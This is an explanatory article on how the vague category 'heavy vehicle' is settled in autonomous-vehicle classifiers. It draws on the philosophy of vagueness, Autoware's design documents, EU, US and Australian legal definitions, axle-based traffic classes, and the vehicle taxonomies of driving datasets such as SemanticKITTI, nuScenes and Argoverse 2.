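# How vague object categories such as "heavy vehicle" are made explicit in autonomous vehicle classifiers

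## Why is "heavy vehicle" vague, and why must the software settle it?

An automated vehicle observes the road through cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Its perception software turns the readings into a list of objects and assigns each one a class from a fixed set, such as "car", "truck" or "pedestrian". Engineers fix that set before the vehicle drives anywhere, and other parts of the software choose a manoeuvre partly by class. Human drivers can manage with looser categories. Most would leave extra room around a heavy vehicle and expect it to brake slowly and swing wide in a turn, but few could say above what mass a vehicle counts as heavy.

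Four vehicles show why "heavy vehicle" is hard to apply. Two panel vans have identical bodies, but one has a rated mass of 3.5 tonnes and the other 3.8 tonnes. (Rated mass is the maximum laden mass an authority has approved for a vehicle, which may differ from its current weight.) A pickup is towing a loaded trailer. An articulated bus, a long city bus with a joint in the middle, is pulling out from its stop. Nearly everybody would call the bus heavy. People would hesitate over the vans, and they might first ask whether the pickup's trailer counts.

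### Borderline cases and ten-kilogram steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* reports wide agreement that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. A borderline case is an object to which the term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when all the facts are known. The entry's example is a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, however carefully anyone measures him. A 3.5-tonne van is likewise a borderline case of "heavy vehicle". An inspector who weighs it and reads its papers can know everything relevant about its mass and still not know whether the ordinary phrase covers it.

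An old argument turns this hesitation into a paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC, who used grains and heaps (*soros* is Greek for heap). With vehicle mass it goes like this:

1. A vehicle of 1,000 kg is not heavy.
2. If a vehicle of *m* kg is not heavy, then a vehicle of *m* + 10 kg is not heavy either.
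3. Therefore a vehicle of 40,000 kg is not heavy.

Line 2 is hard to reject, because ten kilograms is the weight of a full toolbox, and nobody would reclassify a van for carrying one. But 3,900 applications of line 2 lead from a small hatchback to a fully laden articulated lorry, and imply that the lorry is not heavy. The same reasoning also works in reverse, so starting from the lorry, which is heavy, and removing ten kilograms at a time implies that the hatchback is heavy too.

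The argument applies only when values can be ordered on a dimension that decides whether the term applies, neighbouring values differ only slightly, and the term is true at one end and false at the other. Mass meets these conditions for "heavy vehicle". Philosophers call the assumption in line 2 tolerance, meaning that the term never applies to just one of two near neighbours. The obvious way to avoid the conclusion is to reject line 2, but then there must be some mass *m* such that a vehicle of *m* kg is not heavy and a vehicle of *m* + 10 kg is. No competent speaker of English can say which mass that is, and philosophers disagree about whether it exists.

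A speaker who reaches 3,500 kg can shrug. A program with only two answers has no equivalent of the shrug. Suppose it outputs "not heavy" for the hatchback and "heavy" for the lorry, and gives one of those answers for every vehicle in between. Then somewhere in the row the output must change between two neighbours. This follows from the arithmetic alone, so it holds even if nobody at the company ever chose the place or knows where it is. (It may also change back and forth several times, which would be worse.)

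Adding a third answer, "borderline", does not remove the vagueness. It replaces one boundary with two, between "not heavy" and "borderline" and between "borderline" and "heavy", and speakers are no surer where those lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with twilight, which separates day from night but has no clear beginning. A third answer can still be good engineering, because it lets the vehicle drive cautiously in doubtful cases, but someone still has to decide how doubtful a case must be to count as borderline.

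So the software needs a cut-off that ordinary usage does not supply. According to the same entry, a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, and anyone who stipulates such a cut-off is departing from ordinary usage for a special purpose. Stipulating is still legitimate, but since there is no literal truth for the cut-off to match, the entry proposes judging it by simplicity, fruitfulness and conservativeness, meaning how many clear cases keep their old status. A cut-off at 3.5 tonnes is more conservative than one at 1 tonne, which would make ordinary family cars heavy. Conservativeness gives much less reason to choose between 3.5 and 3.8 tonnes.

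Across many speakers, a vague word seems to have a gradual boundary rather than a sharp one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the mathematician Émile Borel's 1907 proposal to represent vague words with probabilities. In its illustration for "tall", the threshold varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so the chance that "tall" applies rises smoothly from 50% at 180 cm to about 84% at 185 cm. A classifier's internal scores can change just as smoothly, but the boundary becomes sharp when the vehicle has to choose between actions.

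### Ambiguity, missing facts and several dimensions

Not every doubt about a vehicle's class comes from vagueness, and the remedies differ.

"Heavy vehicle" is ambiguous because it can mean a vehicle that weighs a lot at this moment, one with a high rated mass, or simply a big one. The choice of meaning can reverse a comparison, because an empty van rated at 3.8 tonnes weighs less than a fully loaded van rated at 3.5 tonnes. A speaker can remove the ambiguity by stating which meaning applies, without departing from ordinary usage. But even when everyone has agreed on rated mass, the term is still vague because they haven't settled how much rated mass makes a vehicle heavy. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) likewise distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several discrete meanings, from vagueness, where a single meaning has fuzzy edges, and notes that some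 terms have both problems. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead treats vagueness as a special case of ambiguity in which the candidate meanings lie very close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"). The first approach is more useful for writing a class definition, because it shows that specifying which mass is meant removes the ambiguity but leaves the term vague until a number is set.

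Doubt about a vehicle's category can also come from a lack of information. A large dark shape 200 metres ahead at night may be a van or a lorry, and the doubt goes away as the car gets closer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such an object a relative borderline case, because it is doubtful only relative to a given means of finding out. Its example is a boy whom people cannot judge by eye to be obese or not, though calculating his body mass index might settle the question. Better sensors help only with relative cases, because an absolute borderline case stays doubtful under every possible method of inquiry.

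The two vans raise both kinds of doubt, which are easy to confuse. The first is whether a particular van has a rated mass above 3.5 tonnes. The van's documents give a definite answer, but the sensors cannot measure it. *Radar-Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, Guan et al., 2023) lists range, velocity and angle from radar, colour, texture and shape from cameras, and distance and contour from lidar, but not mass. Since the vans have the same body, they produce the same readings from the same position, and a classifier that receives the same readings returns the same class. More training will not separate them unless a badge or a number-plate lookup reveals the difference. Engineers who want a mass category therefore have to use a proxy, a measurable feature such as length or number of axles. The second doubt is whether a 3.5-tonne van counts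 as *heavy*, which its documents do not settle.

People judge whether a vehicle is heavy by its length, height and use as well as its mass. A term can be vague about which features matter and how to weigh them, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats this as distinct from vagueness about how much is enough. The pickup alone is an ordinary light vehicle, but with its trailer it is long, slow to stop, jointed in the middle and perhaps heavier than either van. The combination could count as one heavy vehicle or as a light vehicle with something attached. The articulated bus is clearly heavy on every physical dimension, but its use sets it apart from lorries, so a system whose only large class is "truck" would have no suitable class for it.

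Standards of comparison also shift. A van can be heavy for a van but light for a commercial vehicle. Standards vary with the person judging, too. *Subjectivity in gradable adjectives* (Verheyen, Dewil and Égré, 2018) found that the more people weighed, the heavier a human figure had to be before they called it "heavy". The study was not directly about traffic, but two people labelling vehicle images probably don't always share one standard either.

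### From sensor readings to a manoeuvre

How much this vagueness matters depends on what the vehicle does with the class. Autoware, an open-source driving system, is a good example because its design documents are public. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes version 2.0.0 as a sequence of detection (which includes classification), tracking, path prediction, and planning.

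Detection finds the position, shape and class of each object in a single frame of sensor data. Yao and colleagues write a three-dimensional detection as eight entries, (*x*, *y*, *z*, *h*, *w*, *l*, *θ*, *c*). The first three locate the centre of a box around the object, the next three give its height, width and length, and *θ* gives its orientation. These seven are measurements, so a small error in one makes the box slightly wrong. The last entry, *c*, is the class, which the classification step chooses from a list. A typical classifier gives each candidate class a class score between 0 and 1, and the class with the highest score usually becomes the label.

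Tracking links detections from successive frames, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity, by default ten times a second. The software has to judge whether a box in this frame is the same object as a box in the last one, and according to Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* documentation, the distance and area limits for a match depend on the class label. The same page says large vehicles are "difficult to distinguish from passenger cars", so the tracker runs a motion model for passenger cars and one for big vehicles side by side on the same object. This is sensible because it postpones the choice of class. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 handled uncertain classes less well. Every time its classification of her changed, it treated her as a new object, as IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reported.

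Prediction estimates where each tracked object will go next. One of the Autoware prediction models groups trucks, trailers and buces as LARGE_VEHICLE and puts cars into VEHICLE. Its label table has no entry for vans, so the detector has to label both panel vans as cars, trucks or "unknown", and that label determines which category the model receives. If the detector labels the pickup as a car and its load as a trailer, the model puts the two parts of one combination in different categories. Autoware's map-based prediction gives pedestrians and bicycles a predicted path across a crosswalk when they approach it or stop near it. How far prediction should depend on class is a research question. *Road User Specific Trajectory Prediction in Mixed Traffic Using Map Data* compares models that share weights between classes with models that keep them separate.

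Planning software uses an object's class to decide how the vehicle steers and brakes. Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* handles stopped objects that the vehicle might steer around, and an engineer selects in a settings file which classes qualify. For a car, truck, bus or trailer, the module uses checks such as how long the object has been standing and how far it is from a traffic light to tell a parked vehicle from one waiting in a queue. It never plans a path around a pedestrian or bicycle within two metres of a crosswalk, because the vehicle ought to stop instead. A separate module plans stops, which also depend on object type, and applies a special side margin to objects of unknown class.

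The avoidance module also has separate side margins for each class. The example values for a car are a fixed margin of 0.2 metres, or 0.7 metres if the car is parked and a door might open, plus up to 0.3 metres where there is room. These numbers are ordinary design choices. An Autoware tuning guide, for instance, reduces the extra margin for cars from 0.5 to 0.3 metres because its example vehicle is small.

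Under these rules, cars and trucks go through the same avoidance checks. The label changes the matching limits in tracking, the category in one prediction model, and any difference in side margin the engineers have set. Mistaking a vehicle for a pedestrian, or the reverse, is more serious because the system then applies a different set of rules. A person pushing a bicycle could be labeled either "pedestrian" or "bicycle", but this would hardly matter at the crosswalk, where the same rules apply to both. Even a very blurred boundary between two classes can be harmless, as long as the autonomous vehicle behaves the same way under either label.

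The planner does not rely only on the class. Autoware also sends it the raw points that belong to obstacles of any kind, so an object with the wrong label, or none, can still be treated as an obstacle. A planner could also, in principle, compromise on some choices. If a van scores 0.5 as a car and 0.5 as a truck, the software could use a side margin halfway between the two. But it cannot compromise between stopping for an object and driving around it. Nor can it put off the decision until the class is certain, because a new set of tracked objects arrives every tenth of a second and doing nothing is also a manoeuvre.

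### Three places to draw the line

People can put the missing boundary into the system at three points. They can write it into a definition, such as a law or labelling guide that counts a vehicle as heavy if its rated mass is above 3.5 tonnes. They can put it into the labels, when human annotators assign a class to each van in thousands of recorded images, with or without a clear rule. Or they can set it as a decision threshold, the class score above which the system treats an object as belonging to the class.

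Autoware uses a related kind of threshold to determine whether to keep a detection at all. One of its detectors keeps objects that score at least 0.2, while another has a cut-off of 0.35, so a score of 0.3 is high enough only for the first. Where to set such a threshold depends partly on how serious the possible mistakes are, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes. The threshold can therefore reflect considerations unrelated to what "heavy" means.

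The definition, the annotators' labels and the classifier's threshold may each draw the line in a different place. A definition may refer to rated mass, while the annotators see only pictures and the threshold applies to a score learned from their labels. Reducing that score to a single label also tends to hide the uncertainty. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this loss in language models that force borderline cases into a crisp label, and the same applies to vehicles. A planner that receives only the label "truck" cannot distinguish an articulated lorry from a van that was almost classified as a car.

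## Where do laws and road authorities draw the line?

Legislators and road authorities needed to define heavy vehicles long before perception software existed, and they set several different boundaries. Among the laws below, the lowest threshold for "heavy" is 3.5 tonnes and the highest is about 11.8 tonnes, while some authorities ignore mass and count axles. An engineer who borrows an official definition therefore needs to know its original purpose.

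### Limits in tonnes and pounds

European vehicle categories come from type-approval, the procedure by which an authority certifies a vehicle model before it goes on sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) classifies vehicles first by purpose and then by mass. Category N is for vehicles built mainly to carry goods. N1 vehicles have a maximum mass of up to 3.5 tonnes, N2 vehicles up to 12 tonnes, and N3 vehicles more than 12 tonnes. Category M is for passenger vehicles. Those with more than eight seats besides the driver's are M2 up to 5 tonnes and M3 above that. Trailers have their own category, O, with limits at 0.75, 3.5 and 10 tonnes.

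The European Union defines "maximum mass" in Annex I to the Regulation as the technically permissible maximum laden mass. This is a rated mass, so a van stays in the same category when its driver unloads it.

Other European laws use the word "heavy" for vehicles above the same limit, although none of these categories has it in its name. The European Union's (2025) road-charging Directive defines a heavy-duty vehicle as one with a rated mass above 3.5 tonnes. It defines a bus as a heavy-duty vehicle for more than eight passengers besides the driver, while a minibus is by definition light-duty.

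The United States has eight weight classes, which rest on the gross vehicle weight rating (GVWR), the maximum weight that the manufacturer specifies for the vehicle with its fluids, passengers and cargo. The Alternative Fuels Data Center's *Vehicle Weight Classes & Categories* (2025), a US Department of Energy chart, sorts them into three groups:

- light duty (classes 1 and 2), up to 10,000 pounds, or about 4.5 tonnes
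- medium duty (classes 3 to 6), from 10,001 to 26,000 pounds
- heavy duty (classes 7 and 8), above 26,000 pounds, or about 11.8 tonnes

A ten-tonne lorry is thus heavy-duty on a European toll road but medium-duty in this chart. The definition also varies within the United States. In the fuel-economy rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Heavy-duty vocational vehicle* (2011) starts that category above 8,500 pounds, about 3.9 tonnes, and excludes "heavy-duty" pickups and vans, which have their own category.

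Under Australia's Heavy Vehicle National Law, a vehicle is heavy if its gross vehicle mass or aggregate trailer mass exceeds 4.5 tonnes, and so is any combination that includes such a vehicle. The National Heavy Vehicle Regulator (NHVR) quotes this definition, from section 6 of the law, in *Heavy Vehicle National Law*, a guide for judges and lawyers. The NHVR's *What is a heavy vehicle?* explains that gross vehicle mass is again a rating that the manufacturer specifies. The law covers the whole country except Western Australia and the Northern Territory, according to the National Transport Commission's page *Heavy Vehicle National Law*.

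The Australian rule for combinations does not add the ratings together. A pickup rated at 3.4 tonnes towing a trailer rated at 3.5 tonnes is not a heavy vehicle, although the ratings total 6.9 tonnes, while a lone truck rated at 4.6 tonnes is.

### Why the limits differ

A European rule requires all N2 and N3 vehicles to have speed limiters set so that they cannot exceed 90 km/h. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) explains that limiters are needed for safety because lorries and buses have powerful engines for climbing hills, and on level roads these engines can push them to speeds that their brakes and tyres are not built for.

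The weight limit for a toll can depend on the cost of collecting it, which has no bearing on how a lorry brakes or turns. According to Transport & Environment's *Bringing the Eurovignette into the electronic age*, the 1999 road-charging Directive at first covered only goods vehicles above 12 tonnes. After a 2011 amendment, the European Union still let member states exempt vehicles below 12 tonnes if, for example, charging them would divert traffic and cause congestion or danger elsewhere, or would cost more than 30% of the extra revenue to administer.

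Under Pennsylvania's *Non-commercial license classes*, a driver needs a class B licence for a single vehicle with an actual or rated weight of 26,001 pounds or more. A class A licence is for combinations of at least 26,001 pounds in which the trailer alone is at least 10,001 pounds. Pennsylvania therefore considers the total weight of a combination, which the Australian definition leaves out.

Electric vans show how a weight limit can stop serving its purpose. Batteries add weight, so an electric van can exceed 3.5 tonnes and become an N2 vehicle, while a diesel van that carries the same payload and does the same work stays in N1. The two test vans could be such a pair. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting electric N2 vehicles between 3.5 and 4.25 tonnes from the speed limiter requirement. European licensing law already allows member states to let people who have held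 an ordinary car licence for at least two years drive alternatively fuelled goods vehicles of up to 4.25 tonnes. From 26 November 2027, all member states must allow this.

The Commission argues that modern vehicles have driver assistance, including intelligent speed assistance, that did not exist when the limiter rule was extended to N2 vehicles in 2002. But a new diesel van rated at 4 tonnes can have the same equipment and would still need a limiter. The better argument for the exemption is fairness to businesses, because the electric van does the same job as a lighter diesel one, though its brakes must still stop the extra weight of the battery. The European Transport Safety Council opposes the change as a weakening of safety standards for electric vans (ETSC, 2026).

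Three European Parliament committees have backed the exemption, subject to periodic evaluation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*. The exemption is not yet law, and Parliament expects to vote on its negotiating position in December 2026.

A related proposal could require tachographs, which record driving and rest times, in some lighter vans but not in some heavier ones. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IX* (2026), the Netherlands observed that electric vans of 2.5 to 3.5 tonnes would need a tachograph for international trips, while vans of 3.5 to 4.25 tonnes used for domestic trips would not. No single mass limit could reproduce that rule, because it also depends on where the van goes.

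### Counting axles

People who monitor traffic need classes that roadside equipment can record as vehicles pass. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Monitoring Guide* (2022) has thirteen classes, none defined by mass. Cars are class 2. Class 3 holds other vehicles with two axles and four tyres, including pickups, vans, ambulances and minibuses. Buses with six tyres or at least three axles are class 4. Trucks are divided among classes 5 to 13 by their axles and trailers. A van with two tyres at each end of its back axle has six tyres, so it belongs to class 5.

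This numbering is easy to confuse with the eight weight classes. Class 8 in the weight scheme covers vehicles rated above 33,000 pounds, while class 8 in the axle scheme covers trucks with one trailer and no more than four axles in total.

Axles matter to road authorities partly because they carry the load that wears out the pavement. *Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) Vehicle Classes with Descriptions*, a table from Yolo County, California, gives each class a traffic factor relative to a car. Pickups and vans count as 1, a two-axle truck with six tyres as 103, a bus as 969 and a five-axle truck with one trailer as 2,970. These are one county's figures, but they show why someone planning road repairs would separate a van from a small truck and care little whether the van was rated at 3.5 or 3.8 tonnes.

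Many trucks can lift an axle off the road when they are empty, and the guide recommends counting only the axles that are down. The same truck can therefore belong to one class when loaded and another when empty. Automatic equipment has such trouble telling class 3 from class 2 that the guide allows analysts to merge them. In *FHWA Vehicle Types*, the Federal Highway Administration explains that automatic classifiers need an algorithm to interpret the spacing between axles, but it endorses none because typical spacings vary between states.

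Some of the definitions still contain vague words. A pickup pulling a "light" trailer stays in class 3, but the definition sets no weight limit for a light trailer. States' own rules differ on this. In a pavement study, the Federal Highway Administration found that some states put cars or pickups with trailers in class 8, among the trucks. This adds light axles to class 8 and distorts the estimated loads for the whole class.

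### The Austroads concept scheme

A road authority that adds cameras to its axle sensors can record more than axles. Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, has drafted a scheme that keeps camera evidence separate from axle-sensor evidence. The draft, *Concept CORE and PLUSSES Classification Scheme* (July 2025), is marked "for illustration only", so its codes may change.

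Every road user gets a core class, which is meant to be highly accurate and stable over time. Class 1 is a short vehicle, and class 2 is a short vehicle that is towing. Classes 3 to 12, which the draft groups as heavy vehicles, run from a two-axle truck or bus to a triple road train (a truck pulling three trailers). Class 19, "unmatched", is for anything outside the definitions. Classes 21 to 23 cover walkers, users of assisted mobility devices, and riders.

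A site with suitable technology can add a visual label. Short vehicles can be labelled as a car (SV01), an SUV or four-wheel drive (SV02), a ute, the Australian word for a pickup (SV03), or a van (SV04). Heavy vehicles have fourteen labels, HV01 to HV14. Four describe buses, from a minibus to an articulated or double-decker bus, and most of the rest describe trucks by equipment or load, such as a concrete mixer, a crane or a flatbed. The draft lists an empty flatbed (HV07) separately from a laden one (HV08), so a visual label, unlike a rating, can show whether a flatbed is currently loaded.

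HV99 means "heavy vehicle type not determined". With this code, an operator can give every detected vehicle a complete set of labels without guessing whether a large shape is a box truck or a coach. The code still assumes that the vehicle is heavy, and a matching code, SV99, covers short vehicles. The draft has no visual code for a vehicle that might be either, so someone must choose between short and heavy when assigning the core class. The core class "unmatched" doesn't cover this uncertainty, because it means that a vehicle fits no definition.

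The Austroads draft also gives no length or axle spacing to separate short vehicles from heavy ones. It calls class 1 a "short vehicle" and class 3 a "two axle rigid truck or bus". Its use of "heavy" differs from that of the national law, since a small two-axle truck rated at 4.4 tonnes would be heavy in the draft but not under the law. HV01 counts minibuses as heavy, the European toll Directive counts them as light-duty, and the American axle scheme puts those with four tyres in class 3 with vans.

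If a site cannot determine the core classes well enough, the draft allows classification by length instead, though this is less preferred. Vehicles under 6 metres are classed as short, those from 6 to under 13 metres as medium, those from 13 to under 21 metres as long, and those 21 metres or longer as combinations.

For pedestrians and cyclists, several visual labels can apply at once. An observer could record a person pushing a bicycle as walking (AC01) with a bicycle as the associated device (AD07), but would still have to choose between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" for the core class.

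### The four test vehicles compared

The comparison uses assumed measurements. Both vans are 5.9 metres long and have two axles and four tyres. The pickup has a rated mass of 3.2 tonnes and its two-axle trailer 3 tonnes, and together they are 11 metres long. The bus has a rated mass of 28 tonnes, three axles and a length of 18 metres.

| Scheme | Van, 3.5 t | Van, 3.8 t | Pickup and trailer | Articulated bus |
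|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU type-approval | N1 | N2 | Pickup N1, trailer O2 | M3 |
| EU road charging | Light-duty | Heavy-duty | Pickup light-duty | Heavy-duty |
| US weight classes | Class 2, light duty | Class 2, light duty | Pickup class 2, light duty | Class 8, heavy duty |
| Australian national law | Not heavy | Not heavy | Not heavy | Heavy |
| Federal Highway Administration axle classes | Class 3 | Class 3 | Class 3, or class 8 in some states | Class 4, bus |
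| Austroads draft, core and visual | Class 1, SV04 | Class 1, SV04 | Class 2, SV03 | Class 6, HV03 |
| Austroads draft, length only | Short | Short | Medium | Long |

Only the European schemes separate the two vans. The American weight classes and the Australian law also use rated mass, but their limits are above 3.8 tonnes. They would separate two otherwise identical vans rated at 4.4 and 4.6 tonnes.

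A pickup towing a trailer is classified least consistently. European type-approval assigns the pickup and the trailer separate categories and has no category for the combination. The Austroads core scheme classes the combination as a short vehicle. Classification by length alone puts it in the "medium" band, which roughly corresponds to rigid trucks and buses, because a length sensor measures the pickup and trailer together.

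All seven rows place the bus among the larger vehicles, but they differ in which vehicles they group it with. The American axle scheme has a class for buses, whereas Austroads core class 6 includes both the bus and three-axle articulated trucks, and only the visual label identifies the bus.

### A rating that sensors cannot see

The main obstacle for a camera or lidar is that most of these legal limits use rated mass, which has no fixed outward appearance. The manufacturer writes it on a plate. In its vehicle-marking rules, the European Union (2025) defines this statutory plate as one that informs the authorities about the permissible maximum laden masses. American plates are normally on the door or glove box, according to J. J. Keller's compliance guide *Vehicle weight*. An inspector can open the door to read the plate, but the sensors on a car in the next lane have no view of it.

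Body shape is not enough to determine a vehicle's weight class. The Department of Energy's illustrated list of weight classes puts "cargo van" in both class 1 and class 2, so even software that recognises cargo vans perfectly can't determine their class from shape alone. Length and axle count don't determine the class of the two test vans either, so the software would have to look them up in a vehicle register. That works only if it has access to the register and can read the number plate in time.

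Even the right rating may not be the mass that matters on the road. According to the Department of Energy, the largest American trucks can carry 200% of their empty weight, so a full one weighs three times as much as an empty one. Australian law handles the actual load through separate mass limits, and Mondaq's *Inside Chapter 4 of the HVNL* explains that driving a heavy vehicle that breaks them is an offence. Officers can check those limits with a weighbridge, but an automated vehicle following the truck can't weigh it, and a register would show the same rating whether the truck was full or empty.

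## How do training datasets define trucks, vans and buses?

A classifier learns its categories from recordings of real roads in which people have marked the objects and given each one a class. If those people labelled panel vans as cars, the classifier will tend to do the same. None of the datasets below has a class called "heavy vehicle", but every one that separates trucks from cars uses a similar boundary.

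### How an object gets its label

Dataset developers start with a label taxonomy, which is the full list of classes with their definitions and hierarchy. Labelling instructions then tell annotators which class to give each object. A supplier may write both. For example, according to *nuScenes Revisited* (2025), the company nuTonomy recorded the nuScenes dataset with the cars that carried passengers in its Singapore robotaxi pilot, and released it in full in 2019. The annotation company Scale AI reports that it decided on the taxonomy, developed the instructions and managed quality control.

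*Writing labeling guidelines for autonomy and multi-sensor use cases*, by the annotation firm Segments.ai, lists several questions that labelling instructions must settle. One is how many centimetres may separate a box from the nearest point of the object. Another is whether annotators should leave an unclear object unlabelled or mark it as unclear. If they leave every borderline van unlabelled, the classifier is trained and tested only on the easy ones, and its score looks better than it should.

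To make *SemanticKITTI*, Behley, Garbade and colleagues (2019) had annotators give a class to every laser point in lidar recordings from KITTI, an older dataset of streets and motorways around Karlsruhe, Germany. Most of the 28 classes followed two earlier image datasets, so some of the boundaries between classes are older than the project. The annotators had written instructions, videos and regular feedback. They worked on squares of 100 by 100 metres, with all the scans of a place laid over one another. A residential square took 4.5 hours on average and a motorway square 1.5 hours. One annotator then went through the labels again to correct inconsistencies and fill gaps. The labelling took more than 1,700 hours in total.

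This taxonomy has fallback classes, such as "other-vehicle", largely because of how annotators used the labelling tool. After labelling a group of points, they hid it to avoid overwriting it by accident. Leaving unclear objects unlabelled would have disrupted this routine, so Behley and colleagues provided the fallback classes for unclear objects and for objects without a class of their own. "Other-vehicle" therefore includes both vehicles that annotators couldn't identify and vehicles that they could, such as trams.

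A second pass by one person makes labels more consistent, but it can't show how much they depend on that person's judgement. Measuring that requires two annotators to label the same objects without seeing each other's answers. Their overall agreement can still be misleading because some classes are rare. Zhang, Fu and Dai (2019), in *Lidar-based Object Classification with Explicit Occlusion Modeling*, tested a classifier on KITTI objects, of which 62.6% were cars, 10.8% vans and 3.8% trucks. If two annotators agreed on 95% of such objects and every disagreement concerned a van, they would have disagreed on almost half of the vans (5 divided by 10.8 is 46%). Assessing the van boundary therefore requires measuring agreement on vans separately, including when one of the annotators is a vision-language model, which processes images and text together.

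### From labels to ground truth

Engineers call the finished labels "ground truth". During training, the software adjusts the model to make its outputs match the labels. During testing, it compares the model's outputs with labels the model has not seen. Behley and colleagues keep their test labels private and score other people's results online.

They score each class by intersection over union:

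IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of points the model correctly assigns to the class, FP is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN is the number of points in the class that it misses. The overall score is the mean over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

SemanticKITTI counts pickups as trucks. If a model labels a lorry with 700 laser points "truck" and a pickup with 300 points "car", it gets 700 truck points right and misses 300, so its truck score is 0.7. The same output would have scored 1 if the labelling instructions had counted pickups as cars. Both scores measure only how well the model matches the definition it was given, so a model can score perfectly on a poor definition, and neither score can show whether pickups ought to count as trucks.

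### What the definitions include

The datasets differ greatly in how many classes they have. The Open Dataset from Waymo, a robotaxi operator, sorts 12.6 million three-dimensional boxes into only four classes: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. A hatchback and an articulated bus are both labeled as vehicles. The detection benchmark for Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, has 26 classes. *Argoverse 2* (2023) explains that existing datasets had enough cars to measure how well software detects them, but could not be used to measure how well it detects strollers or wheelchairs, or how well it predicts the movement of buses.

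SemanticKITTI labels a van as a car if the driver's cab and cargo compartment form one continuous body, and as a truck if the cargo body is separate. Annotators can usually see which applies, so few cases are doubtful. Size doesn't affect the label, so a six-metre panel van counts as a car.

Argoverse 2 classifies vans by size and use. Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* puts vans in REGULAR_VEHICLE, a class for "conventionally sized" passenger vehicles that carry people and cargo. Extended passenger vans belong to LARGE_VEHICLE, a class for large motor vehicles that fit no more specific class. Common delivery vehicles, such as those of UPS and FedEx, belong to TRUCK, which is for vehicles "clearly defined as a truck". A plain white panel van is thus a regular vehicle, but the same van with a courier's logo might be labelled a truck. Because "conventionally sized", "large" and "clearly" are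 themselves vague, annotators still have to judge doubtful vans case by case.

A third solution is to give vans their own class. *CATS-V2V* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a dataset that two cars recorded together in rain, snow, fog and darkness, divides vehicles into car, van, truck, trailer, bus and others. This avoids calling a van a car or a truck, but it replaces the boundary between cars and trucks with two, one between cars and vans and another between vans and trucks. The paper's main text gives no rule for telling a large van from a small truck.

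SemanticKITTI classes pickups as trucks, while Argoverse 2 classes them as regular vehicles. Li and colleagues give the example of a pickup labelled as a car. *nuScenes* (2020) explains that its annotator instructions were published along with the taxonomy. Outsiders need those instructions to tell whether a pickup or a van counts as a car or a truck, because neither word appears in the 23 class names.

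SemanticKITTI gives a trailer the class of the truck or pickup that pulls it, but labels the same trailer "other-vehicle" when it is unhitched. Argoverse 2 gives towed trailers their own class and splits an articulated lorry into a truck cab and a trailer. A box truck remains one object because its cargo area doesn't pivot behind the cab. Splitting the lorry makes sense for predicting how its parts will move, but software that counts only the truck cab will underestimate the lorry's length.

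In CATS-V2V, annotators draw separate boxes for a pickup and its trailer, then record a link to show that the two are physically coupled. The software can then treat them as one long combination in a turn without a special class for pickups with trailers. Annotators also don't have to decide whether the combination is one vehicle, a question the road authorities answered in several ways.

nuScenes and Argoverse 2 both have a class for articulated buses. Argoverse 2 defines them by their ability to bend and by a third set of wheels that a typical bus lacks. SemanticKITTI has no bus class and puts buses meant for nine or more people in "other-vehicle", together with caravans and trams. The threshold of nine resembles the European passenger-vehicle rule, but an annotator looking at laser points has to guess the number of seats from the vehicle's shape.

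Articulated buses are also rare. The *data card nuScenes*, a third-party summary, lists 1,820 boxes around articulated buses, 14,501 around rigid buses and 493,322 around cars. Since a bus that stays in view gets a new box in each labelled frame, the number of different articulated buses must be much lower than 1,820. A precise definition of the class is little help to a classifier that has so few examples to learn from.

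Datasets classify even familiar vehicles such as ambulances differently. Argoverse 2 includes them among trucks, while nuScenes gives them their own class. The *Mixed Signals* dataset (2025), which sorts some vehicles by function, groups them with police cars and fire trucks as emergency vehicles. That class would be useful for deciding when to give way, but it doesn't indicate mass because it includes both police saloons and fire trucks.

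A person pushing a bicycle is labeled differently in SemanticKITTI and Argoverse 2. SemanticKITTI labels anyone within arm's reach of a bicycle, and the bicycle itself, as a bicyclist. Behley and colleagues merged the two because a single lidar scan has too few points to separate a rider from the bicycle. In Argoverse 2, a bicyclist has to be actively riding, so the person pushing the bicycle is a pedestrian and the bicycle is a separate object.

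### The test vehicles in each taxonomy

The table shows where the test vehicles from the previous section fit in these taxonomies. Where it gives alternatives, the class names alone are not enough to choose between them, and the choice depends on the labelling instructions. Waymo appears twice because its camera images also have finer labels, which assign each pixel one of 28 classes, including car, bus, truck, "other large vehicle" and trailer.

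| Dataset | Both vans | Pickup and trailer | Articulated bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI | Car | Truck, including the trailer | Other-vehicle |
| nuScenes | Car or truck | Car or truck, plus trailer | Bendy bus |
| Waymo boxes | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Waymo camera pixels | Car, truck or other large vehicle | Car or truck, plus trailer | Bus |
| Argoverse 2 detection | Regular vehicle | Regular vehicle, plus trailer | Articulated bus |
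| CATS-V2V | Van | Car linked to trailer | Bus |

SemanticKITTI classifies pickups as trucks, but Argoverse 2 and CATS-V2V put them in the same class as cars. Buses and lorries are in separate classes except in Waymo's bounding-box labels, which put all motor vehicles in one class. Road authorities, by contrast, often group buses with lorries because both are heavy.

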